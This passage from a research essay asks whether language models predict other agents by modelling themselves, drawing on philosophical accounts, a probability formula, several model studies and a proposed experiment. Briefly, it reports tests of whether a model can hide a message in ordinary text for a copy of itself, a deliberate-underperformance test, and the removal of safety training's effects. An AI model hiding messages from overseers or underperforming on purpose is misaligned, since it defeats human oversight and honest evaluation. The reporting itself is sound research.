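Some of the best evidence for simulation in humans comes from studies of emotion. People with Huntington's disease often have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it in other people's faces, though they can still see faces well and know what disgust is. This is what one would expect if people recognise disgust partly by feeling a version of it. The same patients can still attribute disgust to others from visual evidence other than faces, which suggests that people also use inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that people use both simulation and theory, though nobody has established how much each contributes.

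### Turning mindreading on oneself

In the other account of the link, self-knowledge depends on the ability to understand others. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own attitudes, such as beliefs, decisions and intentions, by using the same abilities they use to interpret others. This interpretation is so quick and unconscious that it feels like direct observation. He makes an exception for perceptions and mental images, which he thinks people can introspect. Ruth's pangs of hunger plausibly come under that exception, but her decision to go to the larder does not. If she believes she went because she was hungry, she has inferred it, as the lodger would.

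Carruthers relies partly on evidence that people often make up explanations when they attribute attitudes to themselves. People should make such mistakes more readily if they infer their attitudes from incomplete evidence than if they observe them.

Carruthers also argues against Goldman's account from what it implies about evolution. If reading other minds requires introspection, introspection should have evolved first, and some creatures should be able to introspect but not represent the minds of others. Some people should also have normal introspection but an impaired ability to read others. Carruthers argues that there are no such creatures or people. This also counts against Humphrey, whose introspectionist learns about herself first. It does not affect Gordon, whose account does not require introspection, but Carruthers has a separate objection to him. Asking whether something is true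 may reveal whether one believes it, but it is hard to see what question about the world would reveal what one intends, fears or is wondering about.

Language models learn first from other people's writing, so their history is closer to the one Carruthers describes. This does not settle the question, because a model could have acquired a different method during post-training.

### What each account implies for a language model

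Goldman, Gordon and Carruthers were writing about people, but their accounts suggest what should happen if a developer trained a model in either self-knowledge or theory of mind and then tested it on the other. Theory of mind here means attributing beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others to predict their behavior. The table lists the expected results.

| Test | Goldman | Gordon | Carruthers |
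|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to report its own states, then ask it about others | Improves, for agents that resemble it | Little change | Little change |
| Train the model in theory of mind, then ask it about itself | Little change | Little change | Improves, if it has evidence of its own behaviour |
| See which way its mistakes about others lean | Towards its own answer | Towards its own answer | Towards its general beliefs about such agents |

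An improvement alone would not support either side. Training in theory of mind might simply make a model reason more carefully, which would also help it answer questions about itself. Training in self-prediction might make it better at hypothetical questions in general. A developer would need to show that a model trained for the same time on hypothetical questions about something else, such as the weather, did not improve. The direction of the model's mistakes would also be evidence, because Carruthers gives no reason to expect a model that likes risk to overestimate how much others like it.

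Some results described earlier support Carruthers's view, such as Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion that models describe themselves from a general theory of AI assistants. But Binder and colleagues' models could not have used such a theory to predict the second letter of a word they had not yet written. A model might simulate itself to answer small, immediate questions and interpret itself to answer large ones, much as Carruthers allows that people can introspect images but not decisions.

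### When one's own choice is a good guide

Whichever account is right, we can calculate how much a model could gain by using itself as a guide. Suppose a model predicts another agent's choice between two options, such as whether to accept an offer, by predicting its own choice and assuming the other agent will do the same. Let s be the probability that the model correctly predicts its own choice, and r the probability that the other agent chooses as the model would.

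This prediction can be right in two ways. The model may be right about itself and the other agent may agree with it, which happens with probability sr. Or the model may be wrong about itself and the other agent may differ from it. With only two options, these two errors cancel out. If the model's mistakes about itself are independent of whether the other agent agrees with it, the probability of a correct prediction is

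P = sr + (1 − s)(1 − r).

With s = 0.9 and r = 0.6, P is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. With the same self-knowledge and r = 0.9, P is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The table shows P for several values.

| Self-prediction | r = 0.5 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| s = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| s = 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The formula can also take the form

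P − ½ = 2(s − ½)(r − ½),

so the advantage over tossing a coin depends on the product of the two other advantages. If either is small, the result is small. When the other agent agrees with the model 60% of the time, even perfect self-knowledge gives only 0.60. Raising s from 0.7 to 1 then adds 6 percentage points, while the same improvement adds 24 points when r is 0.9. An r of exactly one half makes self-knowledge worthless. If r is below one half, following it does harm, unless the model knows that the other agent tends to do the opposite and reverses its guess.

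A value of 0.9 for s is realistic for a narrow kind of question. After Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o, it predicted its own choice between two options with about that accuracy. For general tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that s would be far lower. Having more options also reduces the benefit. With three options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two errors match only half the time, so the first example gives 0.56 instead of 0.58.

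The assumption of independence matters. Suppose, with s still at 0.9 and r at 0.6, that all the model's mistakes about itself fall on questions where the other agent differs from it. The prediction is then right in the 60% of cases where the two agree and in the 10% where the model misjudges itself, for a total of 0.70, which is higher than the 0.60 that perfect self-knowledge would give. This could happen if the model wrongly thought of itself as typical, because its predictions about itself would then match what most others do. If the mistakes all fell on questions where the two agree, the figure would be 0.50.

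A model could get better at predicting others by having a less accurate picture of itself. Predicting others well from a self-image therefore doesn't show that the self-image is accurate, and an experimenter needs to measure that accuracy separately.

### What watching the other agent would achieve

Suppose Tom accepts a late supper on 80% of evenings, with no pattern anyone can detect. A lodger who has watched for one evening and expects the same again will be right 68% of the time. If he goes by the majority of three evenings, he will be right 74% of the time, and with five evenings, 77%. However long he watches, he cannot do better than 80%, which he would get by always expecting Tom to accept.

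If Ruth has s = 0.9 and Tom agrees with her 75% of the time, she is right 70% of the time without having watched him at all. She beats the lodger after his first evening, but not after his third. If Tom agrees with her 90% of the time, she is right 82% of the time, and the lodger can never catch up by counting. Her self-knowledge is most useful while she has little to go on, and stays useful later only if the resemblance is very close. In general, she beats a rival who is right with probability q when

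r > ½ + (q − ½) / (2s − 1).

For a rival who has reached 80%, r has to be above 0.875.

She can also count evenings and combine the two methods, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose she knows that Tom accepts 80% of the time, and her guess from herself is equally reliable on the evenings when he accepts and when he refuses. One evening her own inclination suggests that he will refuse. If her guesses are 70% reliable, the odds still favour acceptance by about 1.7 to 1, so she should still predict that he will accept, though with less confidence. If they are 82% reliable, the odds slightly favour refusal, and she should change her prediction. For a yes-or-no question like this, looking inward changes her prediction only when it is more reliable than the record.

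The lodger may also notice when Tom accepts, as well as how often. If Tom never accepts on a Friday, a lodger who works this out will be right more than 80% of the time, and Ruth would need to resemble Tom even more closely to stay ahead. But Ruth can also guess what Tom would do in a situation where nobody has seen him yet, which the lodger can't easily do from watching him.

### People and models at rock-paper-scissors

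Whether r is high enough is an empirical question, and for humans and language models the answer depends on what they are choosing. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared the two in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 computer players with habits, so the only way to win consistently was to discover the habit and exploit it. Some chose their next move by a fixed rule about recent moves, which they followed 90% of the time. Others looked for patterns in their opponent's moves.

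The human data came from an earlier experiment with 411 people, who made 129,087 choices in games of 300 rounds. The researchers had four models play under conditions as similar as possible: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. Each model made 90,000 choices.

They then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short programs and keeps the better ones. For people and for each model, they looked for a program that predicted the player's next move from the game so far and was simple enough to read. Before testing a program on a different player, they adjusted its numerical settings to that player's moves, so that they were comparing how the programs work rather than how they had been tuned.

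The program for humans predicted the models less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted humans less well than the human program did. Both differences were statistically significant. But the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. The researchers scored each program by the probability it gave to players' actual moves, which is one third for random guessing. Swapping programs among these three models lowered the score by at most 0.017.

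All the programs tracked which moves had worked and kept a model of the opponent. They differed mainly in how detailed that model was. The program for humans counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs also recorded which move tended to follow which, and the GPT-5.1 program used still more context. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors in a fixed cycle, each move appears a third of the time, so a plain count doesn't help predict the next one, but a record of transitions between moves predicts it every time. The three stronger models won more often than people did and found the opponents' habits sooner, though people who played long enough reached a similar win rate.

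If one of these models predicted a person's play from its own, it would probably expect the person to spot the habit too early. This is the curse of knowledge again, applied to skill. The model's own behaviour would be a better guide to other questions about the same game. None of the programs, including the human one, took into account that the opponent might be modelling them in return, so a model could correctly infer from itself that a person would not consider this either. Most of the programs, including the human one, also tended to repeat a move. How closely a model resembles a person therefore depends on how detailed the question is.

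Wang and colleagues did not measure r, because they did not measure how often a person and a model choose the same move in the same position. They also studied only one game and an average human player, and they present their programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. Expert players might be closer to the models. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that a model can treat people as copies of itself. It also gives some support for treating a similar model that way, which fits the earlier finding that a model's judgements match those of related models better than those of unrelated ones.

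### Does a system that predicts text need introspection?

Sceptics doubt that introspection would be useful to a language model. Knowing how people think helps a model predict text that people wrote much more than knowing how the model itself works, because human brains produced the text. A person can use introspection to guess what someone else will write because their brains work in similar ways, but a model is not guaranteed to work like the people it predicts. In the formula, training on text raises the observer's accuracy, but it raises r only where imitating people happens to make the model resemble them.

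Later stages of training do not obviously change this. Training on people's preferences rewards a model for knowing what users like. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, rewards it for noticing that an approach has failed, but it can often do that by rereading what it has written. Also, in the text a model learns from, "I" nearly always refers to somebody else. If a stranger writes "When I try to remember my grandmother's kitchen, I", the model's own states don't help it complete the sentence, and it could keep ignoring them when the "I" is an assistant.

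The usual reply is that human text is full of introspective reports. People write diaries, confessions and novels, and explain on forums why they ended their marriages. To predict such writing, a model has to learn how the mental states people report relate to what they did before and after. Perhaps the easiest way to learn this is to develop similar states and report on them.

Training a model to imitate people's self-reports may also teach it to act a part. The training rewards the model for convincingly saying what a human would say about their own thinking, which is true of the model only if it works as a human does. For example, a model that adds two numbers by a method no schoolchild uses would still have to claim that it carried the one to imitate people well. Wherever the model's thinking differs from a human's, this kind of training would make its self-reports less accurate.

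The reply is therefore a weak defence of introspection, but it strengthens the sceptics' argument about predicting people. Humphrey's introspectionist knew from her own experience how hunger leads a person to look for food. A model trained on thousands of people's accounts of doing so has learned the same connection from many more people. Self-knowledge may therefore add little to its predictions about humans.

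The argument is weaker when the target is a new model, which people have written little about, and weakest when the target is a copy of the predicting model. For a copy, r in the formula is close to 1, so the model's prediction is about as good as its self-knowledge. The sceptics are right that pretraining gives a model no reason to develop this ability, but other training could, as the self-prediction experiments show.

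### Machines built to start from themselves

Some researchers have built this method into a machine instead of waiting for it to appear. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which predates today's language models, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained software agents on games in which each player had a hidden goal and the rewards depended on both goals. An agent used its own policy to predict what the other player would do, and updated its estimate of the other's goal as the game went on. This is close to simulation as Gordon describes it, because the agent applied its own decision-making to someone else's goal. The agents learned to play better by using these estimates, in both cooperative and competitive games.

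A robot with a Consequence Engine does something similar with physical actions. It uses a model of itself to predict the consequences of what it might do, and from there it predicts the actions of another agent. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) mentions it as one of the few designs that use a simulation of the self this way.

Cuzzolin proposes eight principles for a machine that understands other minds. One is that, when a machine has no evidence about another agent, it should use its own thinking to simulate that agent, at least if the two are similar enough. This agrees with the arithmetic above, where one's own case is most useful when there is no other evidence. Another principle is that the machine should combine simulation with hypotheses that it tests. For example, if a friend taps nervously on the table and we can't tell whether he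 is bored or worried, we can ask him a careful question. Cuzzolin reports no experiment that compares a machine built this way with one that starts from observation alone.

Cuzzolin finds little existing work that follows the principle of starting from oneself. He says methods that reason explicitly about probabilities could begin from a model of the self, but apparently nobody has published one that does. He also says methods based on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, do not quite meet the principle because they look only outward. That claim is too sweeping, since Raileanu and colleagues' agents learned from rewards and did model others on themselves.

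Using self-simulation as a starting point for understanding others is, he writes, an "exciting research avenue for future work" on large language models. He is encouraged by studies of whether models can recognise and describe their own identity, which he treats as the first step. This is a small step, because a model can state its name correctly without being able to predict any of its own choices.

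## Tests that compare modelling oneself with modelling others

The gain premise is that a model can predict others better by using what it knows about itself. Researchers could test this by improving a model's self-knowledge and checking whether its predictions of others improve. Searches of the preprint literature in October 2026 found no study that trained or measured a model's access to itself and then tested how well it predicted people. The closest is a small test by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict itself and then had it coordinate with copies of itself. Two other studies compare how models treat their own minds with how well they understand other minds, but neither measures privileged access.

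### A game about who knows what

In a classic test of theory of mind, a character sees an object put somewhere and leaves the room, and then someone moves the object. A child who says the character will look in the old place understands that other people can have false beliefs. Language models do well on such tests, but their training text probably includes many versions of them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore introduces a game in which a player has to act on what others know instead of describing it. Distinctive phrases from the game were rare or absent in four public collections of training text totalling about 4.6 trillion tokens.

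The player under test and a teammate, B, play against C and D. A short text describes a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Players put objects into these containers, move them around, and leave or come back. Nobody can see inside a container, but everyone in the room knows about each move. A player outside learns only who goes in and out. The experimenter then announces which player will name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the player under test can give up half a point to ask someone what a container holds or to tell someone, or can pass without losing anything.

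In one scenario, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to name the contents of the bag, B will say "apple", so the player should pay to tell B about the ball.

Ackerman used four conditions.

| Condition | What the player has to work out | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | Whether the player's own information may be out of date | Ask B if so, otherwise pass |
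| Teammate's knowledge | Whether B missed a change or was there for the last one | Tell B after a missed change, otherwise pass |
| True or false belief | Whether what B last saw is still true, or has become true again | Tell B if it is false, otherwise pass |
| Teammate or opponent | Which side the player who must answer is on | Share information within the team, but pass or lie if an opponent must answer |

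Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024 on 26 scenarios, running each scenario ten times with different objects. Ten people recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment played each scenario once. They did well in every condition, which shows that the game is playable, though ten such volunteers can't represent people in general. A player who always chose the same action would score 50% in any condition.

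Most models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they had to act without writing out their reasoning. Several newer ones reached human level at tracking other players' knowledge, but no model did notably better than chance at tracking its own. GPT-5.2 scored 98.3% on its teammate's knowledge and 50.0% on its own. Across the 22 models that Ackerman ran without written reasoning, the averages were 68.1% for the teammate's knowledge and 51.9% for the model's own. Models that did well on one of the other three conditions tended to do well on the others, but self-knowledge scores were unrelated to all of them. Self-knowledge scores also didn't improve with a model's general ability or release date.

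With written reasoning, the best models became nearly perfect in all four conditions, including self-knowledge. In one scenario, C puts an apple in the box, and the player leaves and then has to say what is in the box. GPT-5 chose to pass when it had to act at once. When it could reason first, it worked out that the others had stayed in the room and might have moved the apple, so it asked B.

### The player called "you"

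The "self" in this game is a character in a described scene. The model has to conclude that this character's information may be out of date, and any reader could conclude this from the text alone. The game therefore doesn't test whether a model has access to its activations, since a model without that access could get a perfect score by reading carefully. Written reasoning helps because it lets the model reread the story and the rules.

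Looking inward might even make the model do worse. It has just read that an apple went into the box, and nothing since has contradicted this, so its activations probably still link the two. To play well, it has to reason that the character's information may be old, regardless of its own activations.

The self-knowledge condition also differs from the teammate conditions in two ways that have nothing to do with the self. When B has a false belief, the text describes the move that B missed, but it can't describe a move made while the player was outside, because it contains only what the player saw. The model must infer that something may have happened from the fact that other players were still in the room. Models may be better at using events in a story than at allowing for events the story leaves out.

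The scoring differs too. Telling B about a change that B missed takes half a point from the team but turns a wrong answer into a right one, which earns a point. Asking B also leaves the team half a point ahead, but a player who passes and answers from memory has an expected score of q, the probability that nobody has moved the object. Passing is therefore better whenever q is above one half. The rules don't specify how often players move things, so a player could reasonably guess that the apple is still there. Ackerman, who chose the point values arbitrarily, counts passing as a mistake in this case.

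Two control experiments address the scoring problem but not the missing event. In the first, Ackerman removed the actions and points and asked six models direct questions about the same stories. The models were right 95.0% of the time about whether B knew for certain what was in a container, and 99.7% of the time about what B falsely believed was there. They were right only 61.5% of the time about whether they themselves knew for certain. A penalty for asking can't explain the lower score, because there were no points to lose.

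In the second control, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew. When the player had left the room, the list added a reminder that things can happen while the player is out. The more capable models' self-knowledge scores rose from 53.2% to 91.9%, although the points on offer were the same as before. These models could act on their ignorance once the list stated it, but usually failed to infer it from the story. Most of the seven weakest models did not improve consistently with the same list.

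Ackerman also varied how much the models had to keep track of. For models without written reasoning, extra events that changed nobody's knowledge made little difference, but extra changes in what characters knew lowered scores. This suggests that the successful models were tracking what other players knew. In written reasoning on the self-knowledge condition, models that referred to the player as "I" tended to do better than models that wrote "you", although those that used "I" very heavily often just kept insisting that they knew the answer.

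Ackerman's results show that a model can learn to track what others know while failing to see that the character it plays might be ignorant. So this form of self-modelling isn't necessary for understanding others, whereas it might be if understanding others grew out of it. The results are also hard to reconcile with a simple version of Carruthers's account, in which people interpret themselves with the abilities they use on others. On that account, skill at judging what B knows should carry over to judging what "you" know. But the difference between described and undescribed events could explain the failure. Ackerman cites research in which children developed a comparable awareness of their own ignorance only after the age of five, so this may be harder to learn than tracking others' knowledge for people too. Even if self-modelling isn't necessary for predicting others, it might still help.

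### Claiming to have a mind

Models might also differ in how readily they attribute mental states to themselves. In humans, this is part of theory of mind, so a model that does it more readily might also understand others better. But developers train models not to claim that they are conscious or have emotions. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked whether this training also weakens theory of mind.

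The researchers reduced the effect of safety training in three small models, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They then compared the altered models with the normal ones on questionnaires about minds and on three theory-of-mind tests. MoToMQA and HI-ToM both use chains of mental states, such as what Ann thinks Bob wants Carol to believe, and the chains in MoToMQA have up to six states. The questions in SimpleToM are about whether a character is aware of something and what the character will do.

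| Measure | Change after reducing the effect of safety training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have agency | +2.87 points | below 0.001 |
| Claims to be conscious | +2.10 points | below 0.001 |
| Claims to be sentient | +1.82 points | below 0.001 |
| Claims to be a person | +1.16 points | below 0.001 |
| Claims to have a soul | +2.37 points | below 0.001 |
| MoToMQA accuracy | +2.4 percentage points | 0.485 |
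| HI-ToM accuracy | −4.2 percentage points | 0.063 |
| SimpleToM accuracy | +0.8 percentage points | 0.752 |

The models claimed much more of a mind but didn't get significantly better at understanding other minds. The largest change on any of the three tests was a drop on HI-ToM, which was close to statistically significant. The experiment gives no sign that claiming a mind helps, but it can't establish that the two are completely unrelated, because a difference that isn't significant may still be real.

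Kim and colleagues found a similar separation inside Llama. They compared the directions in its activations associated with safety, with attributing minds to things, and with theory of mind, before and after the training that made it an assistant. At one layer, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions widened from 97 to 122 degrees, so the trained model represented attributing minds as more like something unsafe. Across the layers, the theory-of-mind direction didn't move significantly towards or away from safety.

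The researchers could not check the answers to any of these questions against a model's activations or behaviour, so a model that rates its consciousness more highly has not necessarily become more accurate about itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, the altered models also attributed 2.28 points more mind to chatbots, 2.13 more to technology such as robots, and 2.32 more to natural things such as the ocean. Their answers about whether they were conscious resembled their answers about whether chatbots are. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion that models describe themselves mostly from a general picture of AI assistants.

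The study therefore has little bearing on the gain premise, since becoming more convinced that she has a mind would not tell Ruth when Tom will open the larder.

### Coordinating with a copy

Binder and colleagues' experiment matched the premise more closely. They first gave a model more accurate knowledge of its own behaviour, then tested it with copies of itself, which it should be able to predict about as well as it predicts itself.

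Suppose a model and its copy have to name the same city without communicating, and the model normally says Paris 50% of the time, London 30% and Tokyo 20%. If both answer as usual, the probability that they match is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

If the model knew that Paris was its most likely answer, it could always choose Paris and expect its copy to do the same, and they would match every time. It would only need to know that the other model is a copy. Binder and colleagues had found that trained models can predict fairly well how often they would give each of several short answers, which is what this strategy requires.

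They tried GPT-4o on a published test of this kind of coordination. Its score rose from −0.05 to 0 after self-prediction training, which they still consider low. They also tested whether a model could hide a message in ordinary text for a copy of itself to read. Over 4,000 samples, the model trained to predict itself did about one percentage point better than a comparison model, but they think chance differences between training runs could explain the gain. It did worse than the comparison model on a test of deliberate underperformance.

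The comparison model was GPT-4o trained on similar tasks with worked examples in the prompt. Self-prediction training made GPT-4o better at predicting its next tokens, but it made little difference to its score on the full situational knowledge test that includes this task. GPT-4o without either kind of extra training scored 0.47, the comparison model 0.49 and the self-trained model 0.48.

Binder and colleagues also trained models directly to predict whether they would change their answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common response. But GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy. This test therefore gives no evidence that Llama has privileged knowledge of this behaviour.

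The coordination test could have failed because the trained skill was too narrow. Besides the gap between single answers and general tendencies, Blandfort and Pawar found the reverse gap, in that learning their rates of behaviour did not help models predict their responses to specific test questions. Choosing a city because one would usually choose it may be yet another skill.

The model may also lack the self-knowledge that coordination needs. When several answers are equally good, two copies of the model have to settle on the same way of choosing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which models predicted which of two equally suitable decision rules they would follow, and all of them did only slightly better than chance.

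A model must also use what it knows about itself to predict its partner. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examined this in games where players win by giving the same answer or, in another version, different answers. In the matching game, models told that their partner was an identical copy reasoned more often about which answers stand out as ones both players could settle on, and less often about what would come to the other player's mind. The effects differed considerably between models that reason before answering and models that don't.

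Models can therefore take into account that their partner is a copy. But looking for an answer that stands out to everyone would also work with a stranger and doesn't require a model to know its own habits, so it isn't evidence that the models used self-knowledge.

### An experiment on gain

Several researchers have trained models to predict themselves, mainly to improve the models' reports about their own behaviour. In a recent example, *Would this change your answer?*, training improved two models' predictions of how changes to a prompt would alter their answers, and the improvement carried over to a different setting in which the prompt contained a planted hint. Zeng and colleagues also had models trained this way predict one another, but to test whether each had an advantage in predicting itself. An experiment on gain would start with self-prediction training and test whether it also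 improves predictions of other agents.

The researchers would take one open model, M, and divide copies of it into three groups:

- The self group learns to predict M's own choices.
- The observer group gets the same questions but learns to predict the choices of an unrelated model, N.
- The practice group learns to answer hypothetical questions about the weather.

The observer group is a demanding control, because it may learn something about models in general by learning about N. N and its close relatives should not appear among the targets in the final test. Each group should include several separately trained copies, so that researchers can tell a real difference between groups from variation between training runs.

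All three groups would then predict agents that resemble M to different degrees. The closest would be a near-copy that differs from M only in its random starting point, followed by a version of M with different post-training, a model from the same family, a model from another developer, and people. The researchers would measure resemblance by how often each target makes the same choice as M on a separate set of questions. If the targets play a repeated game, the researchers could also fit a program to each player, as Wang and colleagues did for rock-paper-scissors. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B behaved differently from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so a target's developer is not a reliable guide to resemblance.

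For people, the researchers could use data like that in *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which trains a language model on a person's choices in one psychological task to predict the same person's choices in another. They could vary the length of the record from nothing to a full set of trials, to test whether self-knowledge helps most when there is no record. The human data and target models should be new, so that M can't have read about them in training.

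Two-option choices would suit the experiment best, because self-prediction training works well on them and they show more about how an agent behaves than the second letter of a word does. If this training raises M's accuracy at predicting its own choices from 70% to 90%, while the observer group stays at 70%, the formula gives the expected gain for each degree of resemblance. The last column gives the largest number of questions each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the 5% significance level, if answers are independent.

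| How often the target chooses as M does | Expected gain in accuracy | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16 percentage points | about 150 |
| 75% | 10 percentage points | about 390 |
| 60% | 4 percentage points | about 2,450 |
| 50% | none | no number is enough |

A study with a few hundred questions could therefore find a gain for near-copies and miss a real but small one for people.

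Training could also make M more like its targets, which would improve its predictions without improving its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar had this problem when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma 4 on its own rates of behaviour. In a test of bias in decisions about people, the correlation between the model's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But the average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of Gemma's behaviour, by 0.12, so part of the improvement came from Gemma becoming more typical. To check for this in M, the researchers would need to measure its choices again after training, in all three groups, and recalculate how closely it resembles each target.

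### Disturbing self-access

If M uses self-knowledge to predict others, disrupting that knowledge should make its predictions of others worse. The researchers could first find the activations that the self group's predictions about M depend on, by replacing activations with those from an unrelated question and checking that the predictions get worse. They would then make the same replacement while the model predicts other agents, and while it answers equally difficult questions that don't involve agents. If all three kinds of answer get worse, the replacement has only damaged the model's general ability. If only the predictions get worse, and predictions of near-copies worsen most, the model was probably using access to itself to predict them.

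A second intervention would change M's behaviour but not the targets'. The researchers could fine-tune a trained copy to prefer risky options, without describing this preference to it, and then ask it what other agents would choose. A model that projects its own choices onto others should now expect them to take more risks, while a model that relies on a general theory of agents should make about the same predictions.

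The table gives the main possible results and what each would support.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The self group predicts near-copies best, its lead shrinks as resemblance falls, and disturbing self-access removes it | The gain premise, and Goldman's version of simulation |
| The groups predict others equally well, but a planted taste for risk makes a model expect more risk-taking from others | Gordon's version, in which a model uses its own decision-making without needing to observe its states |
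| The groups predict others equally well, and the planted habit doesn't affect their predictions | Carruthers's account, in which predictions rest on a general theory of minds |
| The self and practice groups both beat the observer group by a similar margin on every target | A benefit from practice with hypothetical questions, not from self-knowledge |
| The observer group predicts most targets better than the self group | Humphrey's behaviourist, who learns more by watching others |

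The table lists the accounts as alternatives, but a model could use its own choices to predict near-copies and a general theory to predict people. The researchers would therefore have to look at the results for each target separately before averaging them.

Before testing other targets, the researchers should check that the self group predicts M's choices on new questions better than the observer group does. If it doesn't, the training has not improved self-knowledge, and the experiment can't test whether self-knowledge helps M predict others. If it does, but the self group is no better than the observer group at predicting near-copies, that would be strong evidence against the gain premise. A lack of gain for people would be less surprising, since M has already learned so much about them from text.
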